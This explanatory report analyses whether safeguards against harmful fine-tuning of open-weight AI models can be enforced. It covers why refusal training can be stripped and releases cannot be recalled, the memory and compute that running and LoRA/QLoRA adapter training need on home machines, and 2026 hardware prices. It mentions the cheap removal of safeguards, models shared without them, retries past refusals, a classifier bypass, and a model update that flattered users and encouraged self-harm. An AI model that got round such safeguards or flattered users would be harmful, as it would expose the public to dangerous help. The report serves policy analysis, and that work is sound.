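# Consumer hardware and the enforceability of safeguards against harmful fine-tuning of open-weight AI models

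## What open weights let a user change, and what makes a safeguard enforceable

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. OpenAI and Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China have released such models. Developers usually train a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses, and share the altered copy. Governments, researchers and developers have proposed many ways to prevent this or limit the damage, but most require someone who can see what a user is doing or stop it. Outsiders can see little of what a user does with a model on a home computer. The price and power of consumer hardware therefore affect which rules anyone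 can enforce.

### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program for combining them. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, compares its output with the words that actually come next, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the finished model, and it leaves the weights unchanged. The program converts a user's text into numbers, uses the weights to compute the next word or fragment of a word, and then does the same for the one after that.

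Training a large model takes a lot of computation, but the finished model is easy to copy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger of its two open-weight models took 2.1 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). The trained model has about 117 billion weights and fits in a file of roughly 65 gigabytes.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a relatively small set of examples. It starts from the existing weights, so it needs far less computing power and skill than training from scratch. In its 2024 report on open weights, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, expected this gap to keep widening. People fine-tune models to handle a profession's vocabulary or a language that the original training text barely covered. Harmful fine-tuning, which removes safety behaviour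 or adds a dangerous ability, is technically the same operation with different examples, so the training software cannot distinguish it from harmless fine-tuning.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send text through a website or a programming interface (API) and get text back. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models, but the customers send their training examples to the developer, and the altered model stays on the developer's servers.

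Many people call open-weight models "open source", which overstates how much the developer has shared. A strictly open-source model also comes with enough code and information about its data for outsiders to study how it was made, whereas weights alone leave the data and development history opaque, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out. The distinction matters less for misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that access to the weights is what allows someone to repurpose a model, whatever else the developer holds back.

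### Safeguards in the weights and around them

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm, and a well-defended closed model has several. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes those on Claude Fable 5, a closed model that it released in June 2026. Refusal training taught the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, checked each exchange as it happened and blocked those that looked like harmful hacking. The company also searched past use for patterns of misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards.

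Only the refusal training sits in the weights, so it goes with them when someone copies them to another machine. The classifiers, the logs and the list of banned accounts stay on the provider's servers. A developer can release a filter alongside its model, which Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider very valuable in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, but a user can simply leave the filter off. The same model may therefore have different protections depending on who runs it. Z.ai can guard its own GLM-5.2 service, but those protections don't apply when someone runs the weights privately, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

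Refusal training, then, survives the download, but it is unclear how much protection this provides. The training changes how a model responds to requests without removing the information the model learned from its training text. An explainer for policy readers, *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, describes refusal as a thin behavioural layer that sits over this information and that a person with the weights can strip away. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, refusals hardly got in its way. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times, without altering the model.

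Closed models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model or its classifiers into letting a harmful request through. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model immune to them. The larger difference between open and closed models is what a developer can do after someone finds a weakness.

### Why nobody can recall or patch a release

A closed developer can withdraw a model and update its safeguards for every user, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards, and on June 12, three days after its release, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic switched it off for every customer, then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. Anthropic disputed that the bypass was serious (weaker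 models could find the same software flaws), but the recall worked, and every user who came back got the patched version because no other version was available.

A developer of open weights cannot shut off access to copies that users have already downloaded. OpenAI wrote in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models after release, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

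Taking a model down from such a site makes it harder to find, but existing copies still work and their owners can share them by other means. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so no single party controls the supply. A developer can publish a corrected version, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a fix works only where downstream users choose to adopt it, and someone who wants the flaw has good reason to keep the old file. They call release "one-directional". Z.ai, a leading open-weight developer, co-wrote the framework and has little to gain by exaggerating this point.

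### Where a model runs and who can watch

When a model runs on the user's own machine, prompts, answers and retraining stay there, and the developer receives no copy. An outsider may notice earlier steps, such as the purchase of the hardware or the download of the weights, or later results, such as an attack or a fake image in circulation. Neither is much evidence by itself, since most people who buy a powerful graphics card or download a model plan to use it lawfully.

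A user can also rent processors by the hour from a cloud company and run the weights there. The company then has the customer's account and payment details, and a record of which processors the customer used and for how long. It does not ordinarily read what the customer computes, and the model's developer still sees nothing. Renting matters most for large models. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, and that size and use affect how well legal tools such as takedown requests work.

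When the user instead sends requests to a provider's service, the provider receives each prompt and produces each answer, so it can filter and log the text and ban users. This is also true of open-weight models if a company hosts them and the user has no access to the weights. Running a model privately removes oversight more than openness itself does. But a provider that can read its customers' text may still not know who they are. Anthropic shut out all its customers in June because it had no reliable way to check in real time which of them were foreign nationals.

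### What makes a rule enforceable

A rule is enforceable here if someone can make another person comply with it. That depends on who must comply, what anyone can detect, what sanction follows, and how much money and effort evasion takes. The table compares two rules on these points, though both might forbid exactly the same conduct.

| | Usage policy of a provider's service | Licence on downloaded weights |
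|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Account holders | Everyone with a copy, in any country |
| What can anyone detect? | Prompts, answers, account details | Usually only the public effects of use |
| What sanction follows? | A blocked request or a closed account, at once | A lawsuit, if the developer can identify and reach the user |
| What does evasion cost? | The effort of finding a jailbreak or opening another account | Close to nothing |

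Özcan and colleagues describe a case in which a licence failed. Meta's licence explicitly prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but users in China allegedly used them for military purposes.

The answers also depend on one another. A rule deters a user who weighs the consequences when the effort and expense of evading it, plus the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it, exceed what the user expects to gain. If the chance of detection is near zero, a tenfold increase in the penalty hardly changes the sum. This is why so many proposals put the duty on someone other than the misuser, such as the developer before release, the site that hosts the files or the company that rents out the processors. Those parties are few and visible and have something to lose. Whether a duty on them affects what the eventual misuser does is a separate question, which involves the copying of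 weights.

### What misuse costs when people share copies

Suppose that running a model costs a misuser *r*, in hardware and electricity or in rental fees, that removing its safeguards costs *F* once, and that *n* people end up using the altered copy. The average cost to each is then

cost per misuser = *r* + *F*/*n*

Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, cites a figure of about $1,200 for removing the safeguards of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's model of autumn 2026. Someone who does the work alone and keeps the result pays that full amount on top of *r*. Split evenly among the copy's users, it would be $12 each for a hundred people or 12 cents each for ten thousand. In practice, one person pays and everyone else downloads the result free. Tse and colleagues treat this as a risk in its own right, because a single modification can give a great many users a compromised model. Such sharing already happens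 on a large scale. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with tags that advertise the removal of safeguards.

So a measure that raises *F* has to be judged by whether it deters the actor willing to pay the most, since the average misuser never faces that cost. If retraining cost $120,000 instead of $1,200, most hobbyists would give up, but one well-funded group could retrain the model and publish the result, which would undo the protection for everybody. Every user still faces the running cost, because each has to find or rent the memory and processors, however many copies are in circulation. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the very largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

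The formula leaves some things out. *F* recurs with each new model, which gives defenders a little time after a release. A group that fine-tunes a model for one attack may prefer to keep it secret, in which case *n* stays small and the group bears the full cost. A stranger's altered copy may also contain hidden behaviour, a danger that Casper and colleagues connect with the long chains of modification and redistribution that open models pass through.

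### What restrictions would cost

Privacy is the clearest benefit of open weights, but the lack of outside observation that protects it also makes misuse hard to catch. A hospital can run a model on patient records without sending them to anyone. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation makes the political case that a provider can read a dissident's queries and a government can later ask the provider for them. Gladstein adds that closed models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which shuts out billions of people.

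Open weights also make users less dependent on the provider, because a downloaded copy keeps working as before even if the provider changes, reprices or withdraws the model. The June suspension showed how well a closed developer can recall a model, but it also cut off every business that relied on Fable 5, including customers the order did not concern.

Researchers also need open weights, because studying how a model arrives at its answers often requires internal parameters that an API does not expose. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on open weights for some of its studies. Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims, and AISI credits open models with making the market less concentrated. Adaptation benefits speakers of languages and workers in specialised trades that large developers have little commercial reason to serve, though Özcan and colleagues concede that few studies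 have measured the economic benefit of advanced open-weight models specifically.

An industry letter of July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, adds that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. Its signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, acknowledge that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but still oppose prohibition. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed within days and Anthropic did not. The companies have a commercial interest in these positions, since Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models, but the benefits of open weights are still real.

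Most benefits that depend on private use also require a suitable computer. Gladstein grants that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents that activists need. An activist who wants a capable private assistant and a criminal who wants a model that never refuses need much the same computer, so a measure that makes it more expensive or harder to buy affects both.

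## How much memory and computation a model needs on a private machine

A private computer's memory mainly determines whether it can run a model. The memory has to hold the model's weights and pass them to the processor fast enough for the model to write at a usable speed. Anyone who knows the model's size can estimate both requirements with simple arithmetic. Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it, but a technique from 2023 narrowed the gap so much that a machine that can run a model can often fine-tune it too.

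### Fitting a model into memory

The weights of a model take up

memory for weights (bytes) = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

where a parameter is a single number in the weights. Developers commonly use 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB. Quantization means storing each parameter with fewer bits, and at 4 bits the same model needs only 4 GB. A model with 32 billion parameters then needs 16 GB, and one with 70 billion needs 35 GB. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, and needs about 377 GB.

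Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger, because they also contain the scaling factors that turn the short numbers back into approximate weights. Nvidia's 4-bit format NVFP4 has one 8-bit factor for every 16 values, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per value, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Developers also tend to leave the most sensitive parts of a model at 16 bits. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a flagship model of about 379 billion parameters that shrinks from 758 GB at 16 bits to about 230 GB in the 4-bit version, or roughly 4.8 bits per parameter. At 4.5 to 4.9 bits, GLM-5.3 would take 420 to 460 GB.

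A model also needs working memory, most of it for the key-value cache. Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. To choose the next token, a model looks back at all the earlier ones, and the cache stores intermediate results for each of them so that the model need not compute them again. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size at 16-bit precision as

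cache (bytes) = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2

The first 2 in the formula counts the two lists of numbers the model stores, keys and values, and the last 2 is the number of bytes each number takes. Layers are the successive stages of the model, and heads are parallel units within a layer that use information from earlier text. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and 17 GB at 128,000, which is more than four times the size of the 4-bit weights.

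This limits what a home machine can do even with a model whose weights fit in its memory. *K2-Horizon*'s 32-billion-parameter model adds about 262 kilobytes of cache per token. If the weights take up 20 GB of a 32 GB graphics card, the remaining 12 GB would hold the cache for about 45,000 tokens. That is plenty for a conversation but tight for an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) working through a large body of code. Some newer designs compress the cache. Based on the dimensions SemiAnalysis lists, GLM-5.3 needs only about 90 kilobytes per token despite its size, although the cache for its maximum of a million tokens would still take more than 90 GB.

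### What quantization costs in quality

To quantize a model, software divides the weights into small blocks, scales each block by its largest value, and rounds every weight to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. Rounding to 4 bits does very little damage in most tests, even though it allows only 16 levels, compared with more than 65,000 for 16 bits. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises a study by Kurtic and colleagues that ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. An 8-bit floating-point format caused no measurable loss, and 4-bit weights often did as well as 8-bit ones.

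Small models lose more accuracy than large ones when compressed to 4 bits. In *K2-Horizon*, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 84.7% across seven tests at 16 bits and 85.4% in a common 4-bit format, a difference small enough to be noise. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 79.4% to 77.3%, and the 3.7-billion-parameter model from 73.2% to 66.3%. Very large models also lose little accuracy. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a server-sized model that kept 99% of its average score when its minimum memory fell from 646 GB at 8 bits to 370 GB at 4 bits.

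But averages can hide changes in individual answers. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model that picks one answer from a fixed list, using an Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop with 128 GB of memory. A 4-bit version cut the file from 54 GB to 16.6 GB. Over 31,275 questions, its score changed by a net six, but about 3% of its answers were different. Of these, 436 were worse and nearly as many were better. Hardly any of this was random variation, since restarting the same software with the unquantized model changed no answers in a 2,400-question subset.

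Someone asking a model one question at a time would rarely notice such differences. They could matter more over a long task, where one bad step may spoil later ones, and *K2-Horizon* cautions that its short tests don't establish accuracy on very long texts. Still, the loss in accuracy is small compared with the memory saved. For models of about 30 billion parameters and above, 4-bit precision is a reasonable basis for judging what a home machine can run.

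### Why memory bandwidth limits speed

For every token that a model writes, the processor has to read the weights from memory again. It does so little arithmetic with each weight that it spends most of its time waiting for the next ones. Patel and Singh therefore put the upper limit for a single conversation at

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so nearly the whole weight file must be read each time. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits could therefore generate at most 19 tokens per second on a flagship phone, whose memory delivers 77 GB per second, and 838 on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor whose memory delivers 3,350 GB per second. Quantization raises these limits by reducing the number of bytes to read, but a faster processor with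 the same memory would not.

Home computers tend to have either fast memory or a lot of it. Patel and Singh put the speed of ordinary graphics-card memory near 1,000 GB per second, and the fastest cards exceed that, but a top consumer card holds only 32 GB. The DGX Spark has 128 GB of unified memory, which the main processor and graphics unit share, so a large model can use most of it. But that memory delivers just 273 GB per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* (2026).

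The table shows the results of the two formulas for these machines and for a data-centre server with eight 80 GB H100s. The speeds are upper limits for one conversation, and those in the last column are for a single H100.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | 32 GB graphics card | 128 GB unified-memory desktop | Data-centre server (640 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, dense | 4 GB | 250 tokens/s | 68 tokens/s | 838 tokens/s |
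| 32 billion, dense | 16 GB | 62 tokens/s | 17 tokens/s | 209 tokens/s |
| 70 billion, dense | 35 GB | Does not fit | 8 tokens/s | 96 tokens/s |
| GLM-5.3, 753 billion | 377 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits, but needs most of the server |

Measured speeds fall below these limits because the processor also has to read the cache, and the size of the gap depends on the software. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on a small data-centre card. At 16 bits, the model ran within about 20% of the limit. At 4 bits, the speed gain depended on routines written for that particular chip, and routines tuned for an older chip achieved only part of the gain.

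The formula applies only to generating text. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together and uses each weight many times, so the speed of arithmetic becomes the main limit. Tom's Hardware notes that the agent test it used consists mostly of reading, which favours machines with strong processors. Serving many people at once has a similar effect, because one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. A company with thousands of customers therefore uses its hardware far more fully than someone at home with a single conversation, whose processor is idle much of the time.

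### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the largest open-weight models avoid part of the bandwidth problem by using a mixture-of-experts design, which divides many of the weights into groups called experts. A small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. In most layers of GLM-5.3, the router picks eight of 256 experts, and one more is always active. LM Studio's *GLM-5.3* lists 40 billion of the model's 753 billion parameters as active. At 4 bits per parameter, the processor reads about 20 GB per token, less than it would for a dense model with 70 billion parameters.

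At 16 bits, the flagship model in *K2-Horizon* stores 758 GB of weights but reads only about 50 GB per token, while the dense 32-billion-parameter model in the same family stores 70 GB and reads 67 GB. A smaller mixture-of-experts model in the family, with 36 billion parameters of which about 4 billion are active, suits home machines well. A 4-bit version generated nearly 60 tokens per second on an Apple desktop with the M4 Max chip and used at most 26.5 GB of memory. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calculates 10 or 11 tokens per second for a dense 70-billion-parameter model on the same chip.

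The design reduces how much data the model reads for each token, but not how much it has to store. The next token may use different experts, so all of them have to stay available. When they don't fit in fast memory, a user can keep some in the computer's ordinary memory or on its drive and load them when needed. A typical processor reads ordinary memory at about 50 GB per second, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026). At that rate GLM-5.3 could write at most 2.5 tokens per second, and the computer would still need about 400 GB of ordinary memory. With a fast solid-state drive that reads 7 GB per second, each token would take almost three seconds. Keeping the most frequently used experts in fast memory helps somewhat.

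Offloading lets a person use cheaper hardware in exchange for slower output. A 1,000-token answer at 2.5 tokens per second takes about seven minutes, which is tolerable for an occasional question. At that speed, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task would need 11 hours, plus the time it spends reading.

### Memory for fine-tuning

Training needs extra memory to work out how to change each weight. For each one, the software computes a gradient, which indicates how a small change would affect the error, and keeps running statistics on past gradients to steady the adjustments. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts 16 bytes per weight for the usual method. The 16-bit weight and its gradient take two bytes each, and the other 12 hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running statistics. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses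 this figure.

At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 128 GB, which is all the memory in a DGX Spark and 32 times what the model needs to run at 4 bits. Processing the training examples takes more memory, because the software has to keep intermediate results to compute the gradients. Rajbhandari and colleagues reported that these results take 60 GB in a typical run for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Recomputing most of them when needed cut that to 8 GB but increased computation by about a third.

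Adapter training avoids most of this expense. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation), proposed leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. The weights in a layer form large grids of numbers. If *W* is one such grid, the adapted model uses

*W* + *B* × *A*

where *B* is a tall, narrow grid and *A* a short, wide one, and their product has the same shape as *W*. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 contains nearly 17 million numbers. With *B* eight columns wide and *A* eight rows high, the two contain about 65,500 between them, or 0.4% as many. *B* starts out as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. The researchers' hypothesis was that adapting a model to a new task requires only a simple change to its weights, which a product of two thin grids can express. Their results supported this. Adapters matched or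 beat full fine-tuning on several models, including GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020.

For GPT-3, the method cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB, and the trained adapter was a file of about 35 megabytes. A user can load this file alongside the original model or merge it permanently into the weights, after which the model runs as fast as before. Nearly all of the 350 GB was taken up by the fixed weights, which were still stored at 16 bits each.

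*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced that remainder by storing the fixed weights at 4 bits. The software temporarily converts them back to 16 bits when needed and trains only the adapter, at 16 bits. Earlier attempts to train quantized models had failed. *QLoRA* succeeded partly by spacing the 16 levels of its 4-bit format to suit weights that cluster around zero. It also found that matching full fine-tuning required adapters in every layer. The method cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on a single professional graphics card.

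Later measurements gave similar results. *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of financial language models, trained adapters for Llama 3 8B in about 8 GB of memory at 4 bits, compared with 31 GB at 16 bits. The 70-billion-parameter version took 43 GB at 4 bits and more than 170 GB at 8 bits. Training adapters at 4 bits is now routine. For example, *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) used this technique to train a model that describes what proteins do, and reports that it makes such work feasible on a single ordinary GPU.

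| Model | Running, 4-bit weights | Adapter training on 4-bit weights | Full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | about 8 GB | 128 GB |
| 32 billion | 16 GB | under 24 GB | 512 GB |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | about 43 GB | 1,120 GB |
| GLM-5.3, 753 billion | 377 GB | more than 377 GB | about 12,000 GB |

The adapter figure for 32 billion parameters comes from Dettmers and colleagues, who fitted a 33-billion-parameter model onto a 24 GB card. All the adapter figures assume short examples and small batches. Preparation can take more memory than training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in training, describes a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that occupies about 18 GB once loaded. Loading it temporarily takes about 80 GB of ordinary memory and disk space, because its 16-bit weights have to pass through them first.

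### Computation for training

The usual estimate for the computation in a training run is

arithmetic operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token: a multiplication and an addition to run the model, and about four more to compute the gradients. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has about 8 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens, for a total of about 7 × 10²³ operations.

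Suppose a hospital wants the same model to write discharge letters in its house style and has 10 million tokens of past letters. Fine-tuning would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The original training took 1.5 million times as many. A processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would finish the fine-tuning in 80 minutes, or 1.3 GPU-hours. Training an adapter instead would mainly save memory. It would be only a little quicker, since the examples still have to pass through the whole model. Hu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 25% on GPT-3.

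Actual training runs vary widely in the computation they need. Dettmers and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter chatbot in 24 hours on one professional GPU, and a version about half the size in under 12 hours on a consumer card. The *K2-Horizon* team used far more computation to train an adapter that makes its 7-billion-parameter model generate text faster. Training on 7 billion tokens took 64 data-centre GPUs about 60 hours, or some 3,800 GPU-hours. At the speed assumed for the hospital, the formula gives only about 800 GPU-hours, because it omits the extra computation needed for long passages, and the team used passages of up to 65,536 tokens.

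For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the active parameters. Training GLM-5.3 on the hospital's letters would therefore take about five times as much computation as training the 8-billion-parameter model, or less than seven GPU-hours at the same speed. A real run would be less efficient because many processors would have to exchange data, but memory is the larger obstacle. Fine-tuning a model of this size requires a very large machine, though perhaps only for an afternoon, so renting is far more practical than buying.

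### The line between home and data-centre models

A home-class model here means one whose 4-bit weights and working memory fit in about 128 GB, a practical dividing line. It can be a dense model with up to about 70 billion parameters or a mixture-of-experts model with somewhat under 200 billion. Larger dense models would also fit but would generate text very slowly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with a file of about 65 GB, fits comfortably. A 32 GB graphics card can hold home-class models of up to about 32 billion parameters and runs them several times faster than the desktop does.

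Any larger model is in the data-centre class. This includes *K2-Horizon*'s flagship, at about 230 GB, and GLM-5.3. LM Studio, which makes widely used software for running models on personal computers, offers GLM-5.3 as a cloud service. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1,400 GB at 4 bits, more than twice the memory of the eight-processor server in the first table.

Whether an individual can run a model the size of GLM-5.3 depends partly on money, because the few machines on the market that can do it cost far more than an ordinary computer. Apple sells a Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of unified memory at 1,200 GB per second, Tom's Hardware reports. A 4-bit GLM-5.3 would fit in that memory and generate at most about 60 tokens per second. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) names two other options for GLM-5.2, which has the same number of parameters. One is Nvidia's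 DGX Station, a workstation that fits under a desk, and the other is a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards.

A computer that can run a home-class model can usually also train an adapter for it. The main exception is a computer whose graphics card has barely enough memory to hold the model, since training needs some extra memory. One person can therefore download the weights, alter them and use the result on their own hardware. Most people have to rent processors to alter or use a data-centre-class model, so at least one company has a record of the customer.

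## What local AI hardware costs and who has it

Computers for running AI models at home became much more expensive in 2026, after decades in which computation had become cheaper. By October, Nvidia's top consumer graphics card, the RTX 5090, cost 4.7 times its launch price, and the prices of desktops with 128 GB of memory had also risen steeply. The cost of renting hardware rose far less, and people who already owned a suitable machine paid only for electricity.

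### Prices before and during 2026

The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, continued the long decline in price relative to performance. At $1,999 it cost a quarter more than the RTX 4090 had in 2022, but it has a third more memory and almost 80% more bandwidth, according to Lium, a marketplace for renting processors. Its retail price also fell for a while, and Notebookcheck reported that the retailer Mindfactory sold one for €1,999.99, the first in the EU below €2,000. Data-centre processors also became cheaper to rent. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, reported that renting Nvidia's H100 cost $8 an hour at the peak in late 2024 and between $2.85 and $3.50 in December 2025, after more than 300 providers had entered the market.

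Graphics card prices then rose in two waves. In the first, they rose by an average of 15% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *$1,000 bought an RTX 5080 in November 2025*. Prices eased in the spring, at least in Germany, where they fell from 120% of their September 2025 level in February to 112% in May (Khan, *German GPU Prices Finally Retreat From RAMpocalypse Peak*). The second wave began in August and was much larger.

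The most careful measurement of rising graphics card prices is TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), the latest in a series of surveys. For each model, the site searches price-comparison websites in ten countries and records the lowest price for a card in stock. These prices rose by an average of 35% in three months. A Chinese account of the same survey, 3DM's *Hardware Unboxed：显卡低价库存三个月平均涨约35%* (2026), gives monthly rises of 15% in August, 7% in September and 10% in October, which compound to about 35%. By October, the average card cost 44% more than its list price, even excluding the RTX 5090.

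The survey tracks the cheapest card, so it measures the minimum price, and most buyers pay more. Prices in one country can also be unrepresentative. The US price of the entry-level RTX 5050 rose from $310 to $420 in a month, while the price in most of the other countries rose only slightly.

The RTX 5090's price rose the most. On 1 September, the cheapest one in the United States cost $4,999, up from $2,250 a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. Two weeks later, the big US retailers had none left and other sellers were asking more than $9,000, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU prices skyrocket to $9,000*. Asking prices are weak evidence of what buyers pay, but the lowest US price in the TechSpot survey also rose, from $6,890 in September to $9,400 in October, and the lowest German price rose from €5,640 to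 €8,000.

Prices of desktops with unified memory rose less. Nvidia's DGX Spark launched at $3,999, and Funk (2026) reported in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* that the 128 GB model had reached $6,995 by October. Nvidia introduced a 64 GB version at the same time, which costs $4,999 from Dell, so a buyer now pays $1,000 more than the original price for half the memory. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) found cheaper alternatives in manufacturers' US stores on 28 November. A small desktop from GMKtec with AMD's Strix Halo chip and 128 GB cost $3,499.99, and Microsoft's machine with RTX Spark, Nvidia's new chip for Windows computers, cost $5,999.99.

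| Machine | Memory | Date | US price | Price per GB of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (card only) | 32 GB | January 2025, launch | $1,999 | $62 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | September 2025 | $2,250 | $70 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1 September 2026 | $4,999 | $156 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | October 2026 | $9,400 | $294 |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | Launch | $3,999 | $31 |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | October 2026 | $6,995 | $55 |
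| DGX Spark | 64 GB | October 2026 | $4,999 | $78 |
| Strix Halo desktop (GMKtec) | 128 GB | November 2026 | $3,500 | $27 |
| RTX Spark desktop (Microsoft) | 128 GB | November 2026 | $6,000 | $47 |

Prices vary widely even for the same chip. Dell charged $7,901 for a machine with the DGX Spark's chip and 128 GB, and $7,590 for its RTX Spark equivalent. Apple's Mac Studio, the one desktop of this kind that can hold a model the size of GLM-5.3, became more expensive too. Dent (2026), in *Here's Why Apple's Mac Studio Has Become So Expensive*, attributes much of the increase to memory and storage.

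### Why memory became scarce

AI data centres and home computers both need DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Graphics cards use a form called GDDR, the DGX Spark uses LPDDR5x, and data-centre processors mostly use high-bandwidth memory. A few manufacturers make nearly all DRAM, and factory space used for one form is unavailable for the others. By late 2025, data centres were buying so much DRAM that TechSpot's *November Steam survey* called memory prices "comically high". SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes the same demand raising prices throughout the supply chain, including for flash storage, fibre-optic cable and gas turbines.

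The shortage raised graphics card prices by making their memory more expensive. *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Chinese shops were stockpiling cards because they expected memory to cost even more, which left fewer on sale. According to Wccftech, Nvidia and AMD meanwhile adjusted the supply of each model based on demand and the amount of memory on the card. One RTX 5090 uses as much memory as four 8 GB cards, so a manufacturer short of memory has a reason to build fewer 5090s or charge far more for them. The price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB, rose by more than 50%, to $13,250.

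But memory costs probably explain only part of the price of a $9,400 RTX 5090. The GMKtec desktop costs $3,500 as a complete computer and has four times as much memory, though of a slower type. Cards sold on their own had become hard to find. Club386's *Regular Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 cards sail beyond $5,090* counted only five versions in stock at the start of September. In August, HP was selling a complete PC with an RTX 5090 for $4,389.99, which Windows Central found to be less than the card alone, so the cost of parts was not what set the card's price.

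AI companies may also be buying the cards. Amir (2026), in *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000*, passed on reports that server builders were buying them by the pallet, although Nvidia's driver licence has prohibited this use since 2017. The story is weak evidence because the photographs behind it may be AI-generated.

### Forecasts for 2027

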